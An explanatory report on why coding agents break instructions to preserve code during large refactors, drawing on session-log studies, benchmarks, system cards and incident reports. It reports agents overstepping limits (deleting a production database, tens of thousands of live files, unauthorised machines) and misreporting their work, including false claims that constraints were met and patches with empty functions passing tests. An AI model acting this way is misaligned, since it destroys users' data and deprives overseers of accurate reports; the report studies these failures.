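# Why coding agents break instructions to preserve existing code during large refactors

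## Refactoring, preservation instructions and how coding agents work

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two well-known examples. Developers use them to fix bugs, add features and refactor code, which means changing its structure without changing what it does. A large refactor might split one oversized file into several, or move hundreds of functions, while customers keep using the software as before.

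A developer who requests a refactor usually describes the new structure and then adds what must stay the same, such as an output format, the function names that other programs call, or a folder that another team owns. A preservation instruction is an explicit request to keep stated behaviour, files or interfaces unchanged while other code changes. It is one kind of side constraint, an instruction that specifies how to do a task and continues to apply in later steps.

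Agents sometimes break preservation instructions. The patch (the full set of line changes an agent submits) may remove a feature, change a file that was off limits, or include additions that nobody requested. Developers often say in all of these cases that the agent ignored them, although the causes may be quite different.

### What a refactoring has to keep

The programmer Martin Fowler, whose 1999 book popularised refactoring, defines a refactoring as a change to internal structure that makes software easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior". The programmer makes a series of small changes and keeps the system fully working after each one, which limits how far a mistake can spread. Fowler uses the looser word "restructuring" for reorganising code by other means. An agent asked to split up a module in one pass may well be restructuring it in that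 looser sense.

Small steps also have conditions that a programmer or a tool can check. In *A Survey of Software Refactoring*, Mens and Tourwé (2004) use the example of moving a function called `print` from one class (a bundle of data and functions) to another. Both classes must exist, the original class must contain the function, and the destination class must not already have a function with the same signature. If it does, the programmer renames the function before moving it. The paper's fairly simple redesign of a few document classes takes more than 20 such steps.

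"The same behaviour" is harder to define. Opdyke, whose doctoral thesis introduced the term refactoring, required that the same inputs give the same outputs before and after refactoring. Mens and Tourwé consider this too narrow for many kinds of software. Real-time programs must also keep their timing, and programs inside small devices must stay within limits on memory and power.

Suppose a company keeps all its billing code in one large module. A developer tells an agent, "Split the billing module into three packages. Keep every public function, the CSV export and all error messages unchanged." (A CSV file is a plain-text table that spreadsheets can open.) The module has a good set of tests, small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with expected ones, but none of them covers the CSV export.

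The module's obvious behaviour is its output, meaning the invoice totals and the rows and columns of the export. But it also has side effects, such as adding a line to an audit log at every refund. Its speed is part of its behaviour too. If the old export fetches a month of invoices with one database query and the new one sends a query for each invoice, the file may be identical but take an hour longer to produce.

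A program that detects an error by matching the text of its message can break when the wording changes. Programmers may resort to this when a library does not make the error value available to outside code. staley.dylan (2014), in *net/http*, a report to the makers of the programming language Go, described an application that could not properly detect one particular error for this reason.

*Software Engineering at Google* describes this kind of dependency as Hyrum's Law, which says that once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviors will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises. The book's example is the order in which a program lists the members of a hash-based set. Most programmers know not to rely on that order, but a library may send such a list to another program whose author comes to expect it. In the billing case, the finance department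 might have a spreadsheet that takes the amount from the fourth column of the CSV file. This dependency is undocumented, and the spreadsheet isn't in the codebase.

Tests cover only part of this. Mens and Tourwé call an extensive set of passing tests good evidence that a refactoring preserved behaviour, but they note that tests can fail even when behaviour has not changed, because some tests rely on the structure that the refactoring alters. A billing test that imports a helper function from its old location will fail once the helper moves. Somebody then has to edit the test, and an agent that is allowed to edit tests can also remove a real warning. The agent under test then partly controls the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour counts as correct.

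In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers recommends recording what untested code actually does. The programmer writes a test with a dummy expected value, runs it, and replaces the dummy with the actual output shown in the failure message. For the billing module, this could mean exporting one sample month before the refactor and comparing it with the same export afterwards. Such tests preserve bugs along with features. Feathers thinks that is often right, because a system in production becomes, in a way, its own specification. As a beginner, Feathers once fixed a bug and got complaints from users who had relied on it.

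The standard is impossible to meet if taken literally. The Code Whisperer's *What is refactoring* attributes this to the phrase "observable behavior", since a determined critic can object that almost any non-trivial change risks altering something observable. Preservation instructions are useful because they identify which observable behavior the developer cares about most. The billing developer named three things but left out the audit log and the speed of the export. Only the general understanding of refactoring protects those two.

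### How an agent works through the task

On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, instructions and memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message for the user instead of requesting another tool call.

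On the billing task, the agent might search for every file that imports the module, read the module, create three folders, move functions into them and run the tests. If two tests fail because of a missing import, the agent reads the failure, fixes the import and runs the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides such work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and the model decides what each step requires. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops working on an ordinary request when it judges the task complete or needs more context.

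A failing test puts an error message into the prompt, and the agent can address it in the next step. The CSV export has no test, so if the move damages it, no command the agent is likely to run will report the problem, and the agent will continue without fixing it. The agent could write a test for the export before the move, but only if it notices that none exists.

The context window also limits coding agents. It is the maximum amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that the model can handle in one call, including both input and output. The user's requests, file contents, command output and standing rules all share this space. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window, so the harness uses compaction, which replaces a long session history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. The window also holds only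 what the user supplied or the harness loaded, so the agent's edits can't take into account code it never opened or files it was never given, such as a finance department's spreadsheet.

Developers who don't want to repeat their rules put them in an instruction file, which the harness gives to the model. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md. Many other agents read AGENTS.md, a shared format whose website, *AGENTS.md*, reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. A rule in such a file is still only text in the prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and offers no guarantee of strict compliance, especially where rules are vague or conflict. A developer who needs certainty can have the harness block edits to given file paths or run a script after every edit. Blocking works well for "don't touch this folder" but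 does little for "keep all error messages unchanged" when the messages have to move to new files along with the code. For that rule, somebody would have to write a script that compares the old and new messages.

Instruction files can also add work to a task. The sample file on the *AGENTS.md* website includes an instruction for agents to add or update tests for the code they change, "even if nobody asked". In a project with that rule, an agent that added new test files to the billing patch would be following instructions, though the developer who made the request might see the files as uninvited.

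### Five outcomes that look alike

The table distinguishes five problems a developer may find after the agent reports that it has finished. Any combination of them may occur in one session.

| Outcome | In the billing module | What the existing tests show |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour lost by mistake | While moving the CSV export, the agent replaces its hand-written formatting with a library call. Amounts that used to read 12.50 now read 12.5. | Nothing: no test runs the export |
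| Stated constraint broken | The agent changes "Invoice 1042 not found" to "No such invoice: 1042" so that all three packages word their errors alike. | A failure, but only if a test compares the exact text |
| Unrequested edits added | The agent makes failed card payments retry automatically and upgrades a date library. | Usually nothing, unless an addition breaks tested code |
| Refactor left incomplete | Two packages work. The third is an empty folder, and its functions are still in the old module. | Nothing: the old functions still run |
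| False report | The closing message lists the CSV export as unchanged, although its format has changed and the agent never ran it. | Nothing: tests do not examine the message |

The damaged export and the reworded error both violate the developer's instructions. The agent changed the error's wording on purpose, and a reviewer can see the change by reading the patch. It dropped the zero by accident in an edit meant to preserve the export, and a reviewer might have to run the old and new versions side by side to notice. An agent can also accidentally remove behaviour that no instruction mentioned, such as the audit log.

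Unrequested edits can be harmless, and some improve the code. But they still take time to review, and an added automatic retry could charge a customer twice. Scope creep happens when a task grows beyond what the developer requested, whether through edits or other actions, such as publishing the new packages. Over-editing is a narrower term for changing more code than the requested change needs. Researchers can measure it most cleanly when they know the smallest correct fix. A module split has many acceptable versions, so it is harder to tell which edits are necessary.

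Preservation scores alone can't show whether a refactor is incomplete, because an agent that changes nothing preserves everything. A fair assessment has to check separately that the new structure exists and that the old behaviour survived.

A false report is a separate fault from any error in the code. Every turn in Codex CLI ends with a message to the user, and Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Nothing in the basic loop checks that message against the files. If the agent had said that it moved the export and did not test it, the amounts would still be wrong, but the developer would know where to look.

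### What "ignored the instruction" can mean

The five outcomes describe what the developer ends up with. A developer who complains that an agent ignored an instruction is also making a claim about how the outcome came about. The same outcome, such as a reworded error message, can come about in at least four ways.

The instruction may no longer have been in the context when the model made the edit. The developer typed it at the start of a long session, and a later summary may have kept "split billing into three packages" but dropped the clause about error messages. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way and advises putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md.

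An agent may break a preservation instruction because another instruction outranked it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. In Codex CLI, system messages come first, then developer messages, then messages from the user, the person typing the request. If the tool's configuration includes a developer message requiring every error to begin with a code, that rule has priority over the user's request to leave error messages alone. If the same rule were in an AGENTS.md file instead, the user's request should take priority, because under that format's conventions an explicit chat prompt overrides the file. Ranking doesn't settle every conflict, and Anthropic says Claude may pick arbitrarily when two rules in its instruction files contradict each other.

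The agent may instead have taken "error messages" to mean only the text that customers see on screen, and so reworded the messages that only other programs receive. The other two items in the request could be misread in similar ways. "Every public function" could mean the documented functions or everything that any other program imports, and an "unchanged" CSV export could mean the same columns or exactly the same characters.

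Finally, the agent may have understood and accepted the instruction but carried it out badly. For example, it may have mistyped one of 40 messages while copying them into a new file. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also distinguishes misreading a task from making mistakes in carrying it out. It recommends clarifying questions to prevent misreading, and precautions such as controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty to guard against poor execution.

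A developer can't tell from the patch alone which of these happened, because the changed line looks the same in every case. The session log can help narrow this down. Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result in a plain-text file, so a developer can check whether the instruction was still there when the agent made the edit, and whether there was also a competing rule. Misunderstanding and poor execution are harder to tell apart, unless the agent wrote down how it interpreted the instruction before it began to edit.

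## What session logs and incident reports show

Some developers publish their agents' session logs alongside their code. Unlike a patch, a log includes the developer's request, the agent's steps and the developer's reaction.

Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 repositories (a repository is a project's files together with their history) in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories inside the project folder, and date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 came from an early release of a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues describe in *SWE-chat* (2026). About 60% of the sessions were in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest ran from the command line, mostly in Claude Code.

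The team counted a breakdown only if the agent departed from an explicit instruction, or from what the developer evidently meant, and the developer visibly corrected it or complained. The sessions cover every kind of programming work, and the paper has no separate figures for refactoring. It is therefore good evidence on how agents treat instructions in general, but only indirect evidence on how they treat a request to preserve code during a refactor.

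### How the sessions became 16,118 episodes

The 20,000 sessions were too many to read by hand, so the team used a language model, GPT-5.4, in three passes. In the first pass, the model read each session as a whole, because a complaint in message 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in message 3. It described each breakdown briefly and attached quotations from the log. The first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes.

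Many of the candidate episodes were wrong. When the researchers read 100 of them, they found that the model sometimes flagged an agent for behaviour the developer had never objected to. It also flagged failures that couldn't be confirmed from the log, such as not editing a file when the log didn't record file edits. A second pass therefore checked each candidate against its quotations and kept 16,118, or 53.9%. Two experts then read 200 of those and judged 93% genuine. They also searched 30 sessions for missed episodes and gave the extraction an average score of 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2.

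In the third pass, GPT-5.4 labelled each episode by what went wrong, why, how much damage followed and who fixed it. On 100 episodes that the researchers also labelled, the model matched them 84% of the time on what went wrong, 72% on the cause and 64% on the severity of the damage. Two people labelling independently agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, so causes seem about as hard for people to judge as for the model. The figures below on causes and damage are less reliable than those on what went wrong.

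The team also repeated the whole procedure on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.4. Claude found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, and the proportions of each kind were similar.

### What went wrong

The table lists Tang and colleagues' seven kinds of breakdown. About 30% of episodes have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
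|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

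Broken constraints are the largest group overall and make up almost half of the episodes in command-line sessions. Many involve instructions about how to work, as when agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required. Others involve the code itself. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow.

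At least one episode in this group doesn't clearly fit the label. A developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent repeatedly edited the configuration in ways that deleted and recreated the store of user accounts, or risked doing so. The developer wrote that the change had destroyed existing user data. The labelling rules reserve "constraint violation" for instructions that the developer stated literally, but according to the episode's description, the agent should have inferred this constraint once the loss became visible. An unknown share of the 38.33% may be similar cases, in which the agent broke an expectation that any developer would hold but nobody had written down.

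Agents went beyond the request, which the paper calls self-initiated overreach, in two main ways. Sometimes they treated a question as permission to edit. One developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape, and the agent changed the aspect ratio of the whole document. The developer had wanted an explanation and wanted to keep the landscape format. Other times, agents treated a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or change the architecture.

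In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent also claimed to have met a constraint that it had broken. A developer who reads "all error messages unchanged" in the closing message has less reason to check whether the agent followed the instruction to preserve them.

An agent can be right about the code and still do what the developer told it not to do. Broken constraints appeared in the same session as faulty code 0.71 times as often as chance would predict, and in the same session as a misdiagnosed project 0.75 times as often.

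### Why the logs say little about causes

In one of the paper's examples, which closely resembles the complaint in a failed refactor, an agent deleted an artifact from earlier work that the developer had asked it to preserve. Tang and colleagues attribute the deletion to context loss, meaning that the agent did not carry forward an earlier constraint or decision. They attribute 4.30% of all episodes to this cause.

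It is tempting to conclude that forgetting explains very little. The figure can't bear that weight, because of how the labels work.

The most common cause label in the paper is "instruction-following failure", which accounts for 36.49% of all episodes and 73.68% of the broken constraints. The labelling rules apply it when an agent did not follow a clear instruction and nothing in the conversation explains why. Another 26.85% of episodes are labelled "cannot determine". The logs therefore show no specific mechanism for the failure in roughly six in ten episodes.

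The labelling pass also used only each episode's description and quotations, not the full session. If the harness had compacted the history between the instruction and the edit, the quotations might not show it, and the episode could easily have been put in the unexplained group. The 4.30% therefore covers only episodes in which context loss was apparent from the conversation, and the real share could be a good deal higher.

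A smaller cause, at 2.44%, is agents following a default habit instead of a developer's stated preference. Some developers had explicitly asked for minimal scripts, but their agents added checks for unusual cases in data that had already passed validation. Such checks are sensible in most projects, which may be why agents add them even when asked for minimal scripts.

### Fewer breakdowns, and a larger share of broken constraints

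Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 100 user messages fell by about 0.8 each month. Over the same period, the share of episodes involving a broken constraint rose, as did the share involving misreporting. The shares involving faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach fell.

Broken constraints can make up a rising share of episodes even as agents break constraints less often. Suppose 1,000 messages once produced 100 episodes, 30 of them broken constraints, and later produced 50 episodes, 20 of them broken constraints. The share would have risen from 30% to 40% while the number fell by a third. Tang and colleagues do not report broken constraints per message over time, so broken constraints may have become more or less frequent. The rising share does suggest that agents improved faster at writing correct code than at keeping to constraints.

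Broken constraints make up a larger share of episodes on the command line than in editors, but editor sessions had more episodes per user message (0.132 versus 0.051). Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives roughly four broken constraints per 100 messages in editors and two and a half on the command line. However, a command-line message usually delegates more work, so neither setting is clearly safer.

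The paper attributes the trend to training that rewards what is easy to measure. Tests can score working code automatically, while adherence to a developer's constraints and honest reporting are harder to score. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with the logs. Developers may also have stated more constraints as they handed over larger tasks, which would raise the share of broken constraints even if the agents had not changed. Growth in command-line use is a weaker explanation, because the share rose within each setting.

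### What the breakdowns cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. In 8.44%, the agent did damage to code or a system that was easy to reverse. Some of these cases were mild, such as a new test that expected the year 1961 where the existing function returned 1936. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent finalised a release without confirmation. In another, an agent rewrote the project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

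Most of the damage was limited to the code the agent was working on. But 31.03% of damaging episodes on the command line affected other parts of the project, compared with 12.70% in editors, and 7.82% affected systems outside the project, compared with 1.60% in editors.

These figures describe agents under supervision. Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution in the log. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The limited harm therefore depends on a developer who reads the output and objects in time, which is harder during a large refactor with changes spread over dozens of files.

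### What visible complaints leave out

These figures include a breakdown only if the developer notices it and writes about it in the session. If the developer or the finance department discovers three weeks later that the billing export lost its trailing zeros, the session log will contain no complaint. A developer who spots the change immediately and fixes it by hand also leaves no complaint. Logs are therefore weakest at recording the unnoticed loss of working behavior, which preservation instructions are meant to prevent.

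The 10.20% figure for overreach has the same problem, because it covers only unrequested changes that drew a complaint. In the first pass, GPT-5.4 was instructed to skip work that an agent had started on its own, such as "self-initiated refactoring". The second pass rejected 13,778 candidates, and 14.97% of those (about 2,060) described an unrequested action that no developer had visibly objected to. Some of those developers may have liked the change, and others may have undone it without comment.

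The gaps also affect the ranking. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to object in writing to broken constraints and overreach, but often fix small coding errors themselves. Broken constraints may top the table partly because they annoy developers enough to complain.

Some developers may also complain more than others. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Unfixed problems that carry over from one session to the next could also explain this difference. Everyone in the data had chosen to publish their logs, so private company code is missing.

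### How often developers push back

The September 2026 version of SWE-chat has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, far more than the release that Tang and colleagues used. The developers whose sessions it includes had installed Entire.io, a tool that logs sessions and links them to commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. Other researchers have since used these sessions as starting points for auditing how models treat standing instructions. Because the two studies share some sessions, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate samples would be.

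In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions during the agent's work are included. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

The 50.2% of prompts is far higher than the other study's 5 to 13 episodes per 100 messages, but much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Baumann and colleagues count any prompt that corrects, rejects or redirects the agent, even if the user has only changed their mind, as in "on second thought, skip the tests". They also count three messages about the same bug three times. The model that labeled the prompts matched human labels 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. The 50.2% is a reasonable measure of how much steering agents need, but it is a poor estimate of how often they disobey.

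Refactoring is one of the less common reasons for a prompt in this data, behind understanding code (18.2%), debugging (12.1%) and others. Prompts to write code, a group that includes refactoring, drew more pushback than prompts about understanding or testing code.

In the same collection, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into a commit. Humans deleted about 30% before committing, and agents removed most of the other lost lines when they rewrote their own work. The survival rate was 44.3% in the April version of the data, but by September the number of repositories had more than tripled and the mix of agents had changed, so the rise may not reflect better agents.

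Developers also delete lines when they discard experiments, so a deleted line doesn't necessarily mean the agent broke an instruction. More importantly for refactoring, the survival figure tracks only the lines that the agent added. If an agent deleted the CSV export while splitting the billing module, and the developer committed the result without noticing, every new line would count as a success. The collection also excludes sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, which probably inflates the figures.

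### What a single report can add

Reports of individual incidents are weaker evidence. They become public because something dramatic happened, usually rest on one person's account, and don't show how many similar sessions went well. But a good report describes the order of events in enough detail to distinguish an agent that disregarded an instruction from one that tried to follow it and failed.

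A bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, *Composer having a run on neglecting rules* (2026), describes unrequested refactoring during an ordinary task. The user asked the agent to add new states to a large control module. The agent did so, but it also split an existing routine in two and added several small helper functions, although the project's rules prohibited single-use helpers. When the user later asked what a second input was for, the agent deleted it. The user then told the agent to record this only in the incident report, but the agent edited the module again to restore the input.

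The agent wrote much of this account at the user's request, so it is hardly independent. Still, the sequence of events matches both forms of overreach in the larger study. A forum reply calls such rules "soft constraints" that a model may override to finish a task, and recommends a planning mode in which the software blocks all edits until the user approves them.

### The deletion of 48,218 files

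In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data and had told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. On its face, the agent appears to have completely ignored the instruction to leave the originals alone.

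The agent had 11 repair jobs, and the first ten went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the project's own script could not refresh the mirror in place. The agent therefore wrote a cleanup script to delete the old mirror's 7,332 files, which was part of the job.

But the old mirror also contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but points to another location on the disk, and these pointed to the live project. A program that empties a folder normally deletes the contents of each subfolder, so if it enters a junction, it deletes files in the other location. The agent's script had a safeguard against this, but it did not cover nested folders. The script removed 55,550 files in total, and all but the 7,332 belonged to the live project.

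The agent wrote a safeguard for linked folders, which it would have had no reason to do if it had forgotten or dismissed the instruction. It was working on a copy, as instructed, but its safeguard did not fully protect the originals. It then reported the damage plainly, in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this." The failure was mostly one of execution, though the agent's judgement can also be faulted, since it could have built the new mirror in an empty folder and left the old one in place.

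The developer had already told the agent to leave the originals alone. Firmer wording would not have fixed the faulty script that deleted them, but making the live files read-only during the job might have prevented the deletion. A backup stored elsewhere would have limited the loss, but the developer had no proper backup, and the script also destroyed the stored history that could have restored the files.

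An annotator who saw the instruction to leave the originals alone, followed by 48,218 missing originals, could reasonably label the episode a broken constraint, so some of the 38.33% may be accidents of this kind. The account has limits, because both articles depend on the Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It did so with one call to the cloud provider Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports, citing PocketOS founder Jer Crane, that the deletion took nine seconds. Rental companies lost reservations and new signups, and some could not find the records of people who had come to collect a car.

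Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so this was an extreme case of scope creep. In the mirror case, the agent had a legitimate reason to delete files but deleted far too many. The article's title comes from the agent's apparent confession afterwards. Such a statement is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a fluent account of its own failure without a reliable record of what led to it.

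Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. That seems fair, though incomplete, because an agent without the power to delete the database could have made the same bad decision without doing harm. For a refactor, the equivalent precaution is to give the agent a separate copy of the code and no access to production systems.

### What the companies that train the models disclose

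AI companies have described overreach in their own models. These statements deserve some weight because a company has little to gain from publicizing a fault in its own product. However, they usually include few numbers, and they concern coding work in general rather than large refactors.

The most detailed source is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model family. OpenAI took coding sessions from inside the company, cut them off partway, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 each continue from the same point. An automated monitor graded the continuations. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took serious actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although OpenAI says the absolute rates remained low.

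OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model being too eager to finish the task and partly to it reading instructions too permissively. The model treats an action as allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. Such a model could take the billing developer's list of things to keep as complete, and treat the unlisted audit log as free to change.

In one of the card's examples, a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it applied the authorisation to machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped their active processes and removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be gone.

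The card also includes a test closer to preserving existing code, in which OpenAI plants a user's own changes in the files and checks whether the model can finish a task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites alone, and equal to it on a measure that also requires finishing the task. OpenAI had given earlier models extra prompts cautioning them against overwriting changes, and trained the newer ones to avoid it without those prompts.

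Users soon reported losses of their own. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes how the model emptied database tables by running destructive tests. It also describes how an investor, Matt Shumer, lost nearly all the files on a Mac after giving the agent full access to it. These reports fit the warning in the card, but they can't show whether such losses had become more common.

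Kimi (2026) lists "excessive proactiveness" among the limitations of its K3 model and links it to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. When K3 encounters a minor problem or an unclear request, it may make decisions the user did not expect. Kimi advises users who need firm boundaries to write more explicit constraints in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md. This should help when instructions are ambiguous, but it is less reassuring given the finding that agents' most common fault in real sessions was breaking constraints developers had already made explicit.

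In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, mentions trouble with "scope authorization". The model went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to make less effort when a task gets difficult, and describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. OpenAI also suspects that greater persistence explains part of the overreach in GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company has offered a controlled experiment to support the link between persistence and overreach. If the link is real, it is a particular problem for large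 refactors, because an agent needs persistence to move hundreds of functions, and one that gives up early may leave the third billing package empty.

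## How agents perform on large refactoring tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Unlike a session log, it can record faults that no developer noticed, because it applies the same checks to every patch.

Most well-known coding benchmarks consist of small bug fixes. Several benchmarks published in 2026 use refactors that span many files, and on most of these benchmarks, the agents' main fault is leaving the refactor unfinished.

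### Refactors left incomplete

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 tasks from 70 open-source projects in seven programming languages. Each task began as a real commit whose message contained the word "refactor". On average, the original developers changed 11.5 source files, not counting tests, and about 262 lines. Their commit messages were too terse to serve as instructions, so experts rewrote each one to specify which components should change, how, and which behaviour must stay the same. The experts also removed tests that rejected correct solutions or checked unstated requirements.

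The largest task comes from F Prime, NASA's framework for flight software. Much of its code relied on one header, a file of shared definitions that other files load. Over time the header had accumulated basic number types, platform settings, project constants and build switches, so even a minor change to it forced developers to recompile almost everything. The agent has to move the code to a new header without changing how the software runs. The developers' patch touched 244 files, including tests, but added only 591 lines and removed 514, or roughly two of each per file. Most of the difficulty is finding every file that needs an edit.

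Shi and colleagues tested six models, each in two harnesses. GPT-5.2 in a harness called OpenHands had the best resolve rate (the share of tasks whose final patch passes all the task's tests), at 41.2%, or 70 of the 170 tasks. The harness can matter as much as the choice of model. In mini-swe-agent, a more basic harness, GPT-5.2 resolved only 21.8% of tasks and took an average of 25 steps, compared with 115 in OpenHands.

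A task counts as unresolved if a single test fails, whether the agent broke old behaviour or never finished the new structure. To learn more about the failures, Shi and colleagues counted the files changed by two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On refactors of up to about five files, the agents changed roughly as many files as the human developers, but on larger ones they changed fewer. Nine in ten human patches changed about 20 files or fewer, compared with about 10 or fewer for the agents' patches.

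The agents often edited the central files correctly but missed places further away, such as code that calls the changed functions, configuration files and the sample data that tests use. In the billing example, an agent might build all three packages but leave a monthly reporting script calling the old module.

Unresolved attempts took more rounds than resolved ones, so the agents did not simply give up early. In some unresolved attempts, the agent repeatedly edited a file, saw a test fail and undid the edit. Shi and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to keep a coherent plan across many files. That fits the evidence, though file counts are a rough measure. The human developers may have changed more files than they needed to, so a patch that changes fewer files isn't always incomplete.

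Many of the tasks also involve more than refactoring. A model classified about two in five as including a new feature and about as many as including a bug fix. In one task, the agent must make the diagram tool PlantUML schedule its project charts by the hour instead of by the day. An agent could get the new feature wrong and still keep everything else intact. The 41.2% therefore measures how often agents complete large restructuring jobs, and agents did not necessarily break existing behaviour in the other 58.8%.

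### Tasks with nothing but refactoring

Two other benchmarks avoid this mixture. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) contains 1,099 refactorings from 18 Java projects, selected with code-analysis tools and limited to those with no other change mixed in. Most are single steps, such as extracting part of a long function into its own function. The rest combine two steps, such as extracting the part and then moving it to another class.

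On a sample of 200 tasks, an agent using GPT-5.1-Codex completed 138 of 167 single-step refactorings (82.6%) but only 13 of 33 combined ones (39.4%). In most failures, it did only part of the task or made a different change from the one requested.

Xu and colleagues also tried a workflow in which one copy of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the code and another reviewed it. Some of the patches compiled and passed the project's tests even though they contained empty functions. The researchers caught them only because they also checked the code's structure for the requested refactoring.

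In *SmellBench*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with clean code from seven Python projects, had an agent introduce a known design flaw, and then gave the flawed code to other agents to repair. The instructions to these agents explicitly prohibited any change to the program's behaviour, including its inputs and outputs.

The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Qwen Code harness, passed all the selected tests in 93.9% of tasks. But another model gave it only 50.3 out of 100 for removing the flaw. The same grader gave the original clean code 96.6, so harsh grading doesn't explain the low score.

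All the models did poorly on one kind of flaw, in which a single conceptual change requires edits in many scattered places. Repairing it involved 5.7 files on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed only 2.7. The high test scores may partly reflect this incomplete work, since an agent is unlikely to break code it doesn't change.

### Scores for newer models

The models in these three studies date from early 2026 or before. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* has more recent results, on 70 refactoring tasks from 10 projects.

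One of its tasks closely resembles the billing request. A large file contains code that deletes a customer's web domain, and the agent must move that code out of the file and into its own function. The prompt includes three preservation instructions: keep existing behaviour unchanged, do not modify any test files, and make only minimal changes to the other files. An agent that edits a test file fails automatically.

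A patch must first pass the tests. A model then checks it against a list of criteria that human experts wrote for the task. For the domain example, the list includes whether the new function exists, whether the old location calls it, whether the agent removed four imports that are no longer needed, and whether it deleted the feature instead of moving it. According to the benchmark's paper, *SWE Atlas* (2026), refactoring tasks average 18 tests and about 17 list items. Items about documentation do not affect the final score.

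In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, had the highest score, 54.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% and GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 44.8%. With only 70 tasks, each figure has a margin of about seven points, so the order at the top is uncertain. The improvement over time is clearer. On a random subset of 30 tasks, Anthropic's Opus models improved from under 20% with Opus 4.1 to 45% with Opus 4.7 in eight months. These figures can't be compared directly with the 41.2% from SWE-Bench ProMax because the tasks and grading differ.

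Scale AI also compared models in a single basic harness. Between 65% and 75% of their patches passed the tests, with little difference between strong and weak models. Scale AI calls this a high rate, though 25% to 35% of the patches failed at least one test. Some of those failures were in tests of the new structure, so not all of them show that existing behaviour was lost.

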